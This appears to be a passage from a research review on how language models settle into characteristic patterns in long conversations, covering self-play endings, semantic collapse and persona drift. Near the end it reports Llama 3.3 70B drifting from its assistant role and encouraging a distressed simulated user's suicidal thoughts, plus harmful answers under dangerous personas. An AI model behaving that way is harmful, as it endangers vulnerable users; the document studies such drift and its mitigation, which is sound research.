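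An informal comparison in early 2026 found similar differences in free conversation. Two copies of a model talked for 30 turns, starting from one of five open-ended prompts such as "No constraints. What would you like to explore?" GPT-5.2 tended to design systems and protocols, Grok 4.1 Fast drifted into strings of invented words, and Claude models often tried to end the conversation. The final OLMo 3 models had no single characteristic ending. The five prompts were similarly permissive, so the comparison covered only a narrow range of starting points.

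GPT-5.2 ended up writing elaborate procedures even when the prompt told it to talk about climbing. In another run, the system prompt forbade this kind of behaviour, and the conversation began normally but contained a branching decision system by turn 22. These results suggest a strong preference, but the model could have the same preference at every turn without any basin to return to.

A single odd reply can easily be mistaken for an attractor. In one reported conversation between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one copy claimed near the end to have been a human facilitator all along. A reader pointed out that the reply began with a label that normally marks the user's turn, so the model may have been confused about who was speaking. The other copy then asked a question, so the conversation would have continued if it hadn't reached the 30-turn limit. The experimenter had seen this ending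 only once.

### Whether a different partner is a disturbance

Mixed play resembles a disturbance test, because the partner pushes a model away from its usual path. Ko and Geiping measured how far model A moves towards the place where its partner B ends in self-play:

pull = (m − a)·(b − a) / |b − a|²

Here a and b are the two models' self-play endings on the same topic, and m is A's ending when paired with B. A pull of 0 means A doesn't move towards its partner, and 1 means it moves the whole way in that direction. Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, at 0.67. Claude Haiku also pulled all of its partners more than they pulled it. GPT-4.1 nano's figure comes from one partner, GPT-4o mini, so it is weak evidence of how easily other models would influence it.

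Random variation can produce a positive pull even when the partner has no effect. Suppose model A's endings scatter around (0, 0) and its partner ends at (4, 0). If A's self-play debate happens to end at either (0, 3) or (0, −3) and its mixed debate at (0, 0), the pull is 9/25, or 0.36. The pull between two self-play runs of the same model would be a fairer baseline than 0.

The two speakers' endings were also 23.6% closer together in mixed play than in self-play, averaged over 17 pairings. The distance between endings fell by 68.0% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano but rose slightly for Grok and Gemini Flash. Part of the average reduction may be because the two mixed-play replies come from the same conversation, while the self-play replies come from separate ones.

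The clearest evidence that models influence each other is a change in particular habits. Models commented on the conversation itself more when paired with Claude Haiku than in self-play, by an average of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one debate about banning phones in schools, Claude asked whether the two models had tested their agreement or were only reinforcing it, and Gemini Flash Lite praised the question and continued discussing it.

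In mixed play, the partner keeps influencing the conversation, so this isn't a proper test of whether a model recovers from a disturbance. A model that ends between its own usual region and its partner's may have a weak attractor, or it may have no attractor and just respond to what it reads. Researchers could run a better test by bringing in a different partner for a few turns, then replacing it with a copy of the first model and checking whether the conversation returns to that model's usual region. The visiting model's text would remain in the transcript, so they would also need runs with that text removed.

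### Up to 1,000 rounds of conversation

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studied much longer conversations. Three copies of a model talked with no set topic, drawing on recent messages and a store of older ones. Five models each had three conversations of 1,000 rounds, and most other conditions ran for 200 rounds.

The conversations kept introducing new words, but their meaning soon stopped moving away from the start. On a scale where 0 means no measured difference in meaning, the last 500 rounds were on average only 0.19 from the first ten. Reddit discussions moved 0.14 farther from their starting points than model conversations of the same length on the same topics. In a separate analysis of word use, the effective number of topics in a ten-round stretch fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100.

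Kong and colleagues call this "semantic collapse" and compare it to a system returning to the bottom of an energy well. But the conversations could also have ended near where they started because they never went far, with no force pulling them back. The narrowing of topics is better evidence of settling. The models also didn't all end up in the same place. A classifier trained on shorter conversations identified the model correctly in 97% of rounds, and its accuracy rose from 93% in the first 200 rounds to 99% in the last 200.

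The researchers tried 13 remedies. They measured diversity within a run by how far the conversation moved from its first ten rounds, and diversity between runs by how far apart separate conversations were at the same point.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 | Far more distinct words in two models, but less diversity of meaning |
| Allowing longer replies | No reliable gain; runs became more alike in three of four models |
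| Penalising tokens that repeat recent content | Diversity within runs went from 0.14 to 0.11, and runs became more alike |
| Removing the long-term memory | Less diversity within and between runs |
| Retrieving more varied memories | No reliable gain |
| Using six other prompts or sets of personas | No reliable gain |
| Mixing three different models | No gain within runs; runs became more alike |
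| Using "uncensored" models | No reliable gain |
| Steering Llama 3 8B to agree less with others | A measure of this tendency fell by 58%, but diversity did not reliably change |
| Training a model to be more diverse | Runs differed more, but the text became nonsense |
| Using one, five or ten copies | No reliable gain |
| Using two other conversation frameworks | No reliable gain |
| Inserting unrelated text every 30 rounds | Temporary displacement |

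Most conditions had only three runs per model, so the tests could easily have missed moderate improvements. An explicit instruction to be diverse raised diversity within runs in all four models tested, by 0.02 to 0.09, but none of the increases was statistically significant. If real, increases of that size would not be trivial, since the whole distance travelled is about 0.2.

Inserting unrelated text comes closest to a disturbance test. In three GPT-4-mini conversations, the text temporarily shifted the meaning. The researchers added it only to the prompt, not to the stored memory, so much of the original state survived. Kaplanski found a similar difference between showing a model foreign text and making that text the next state. The measurements also compare each conversation with its beginning, so they can't show whether it returned to the path it would have followed without the interruption.

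A single model talking to itself levelled off too, so neither a partner nor mutual flattery is necessary. Kong and colleagues suggest that feedback from the growing transcript is the cause. Some attention heads match the current token to its earlier occurrences and make whatever followed them more likely. When the researchers ran transcripts through Llama 3 8B, the model's top prediction was the most common earlier continuation in 61% of the cases examined. This could make old phrases more likely to return, but the researchers didn't test whether conversations stay more varied with these heads disabled.

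### Persona drift

Developers train chat models to act as a helpful assistant, but in some conversations a model drifts away from this role. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this persona drift in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play up to 275 roles, such as a reviewer, a poet and a ghost, and recorded its hidden states. They then subtracted the average state across the roles from the average state of the ordinary assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

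The researchers then recorded conversations of up to 15 turns in which another model played the user. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about AI self-awareness.

The meaning of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its last reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. If so, the drift should reverse when the conversation returns to code. The comparison doesn't fully establish their conclusion, because the user's message also depends on the conversation so far. Adding the model's previous position as a predictor, or changing the subject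 partway through a conversation, would test it better.

When two models talk, each model's reply becomes the next message the other responds to. If one model's message draws the other away from the assistant role, the reply may do the same to the first. This feedback could help explain Claude's spiritual conversations. They usually began with philosophy, which also caused drift in the models that Lu and colleagues studied. When the researchers pushed hidden states far from the assistant end, Llama and Gemma often wrote mystical, poetic prose. But the researchers didn't test Claude, so the connection remains a hypothesis.

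Lu and colleagues also limited the drift with a method they call activation capping. If the hidden state's position on the axis falls below a threshold, capping raises it to the threshold. Capping at several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a dangerous persona, without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. The correction comes from outside the model, so its success isn't evidence that the assistant role is an attractor. If anything, the need for it suggests that the model's own pull towards that role is weak.

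### Consistent conduct and consistent answers

A model can behave consistently without giving consistent answers. GPT-4o mini drifted into mutual praise both when it debated school uniforms with Gemini Flash Lite and when it debated medical marijuana with a copy of itself, but its opinions were less stable. Ko and Geiping had the models rate their agreement with several statements after every turn, and GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it, while Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout.

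Conversely, a model may answer a factual question the same way every time and still treat people differently depending on how a conversation has gone. In Qwen 3 32B, Lu and colleagues found that harmful answers to a second question were more common when the first reply was farther from the assistant end of the axis. In a longer simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from its assistant role and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

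Asking a model the same question many times would miss such changes, because every sample starts from the same short prompt. Measuring whether a model behaves consistently requires long conversations with different openings and partners. Researchers also need to compare behaviour at the same turn, since a model that is reliably helpful at turn 2 may be reliably unhelpful at turn 20.
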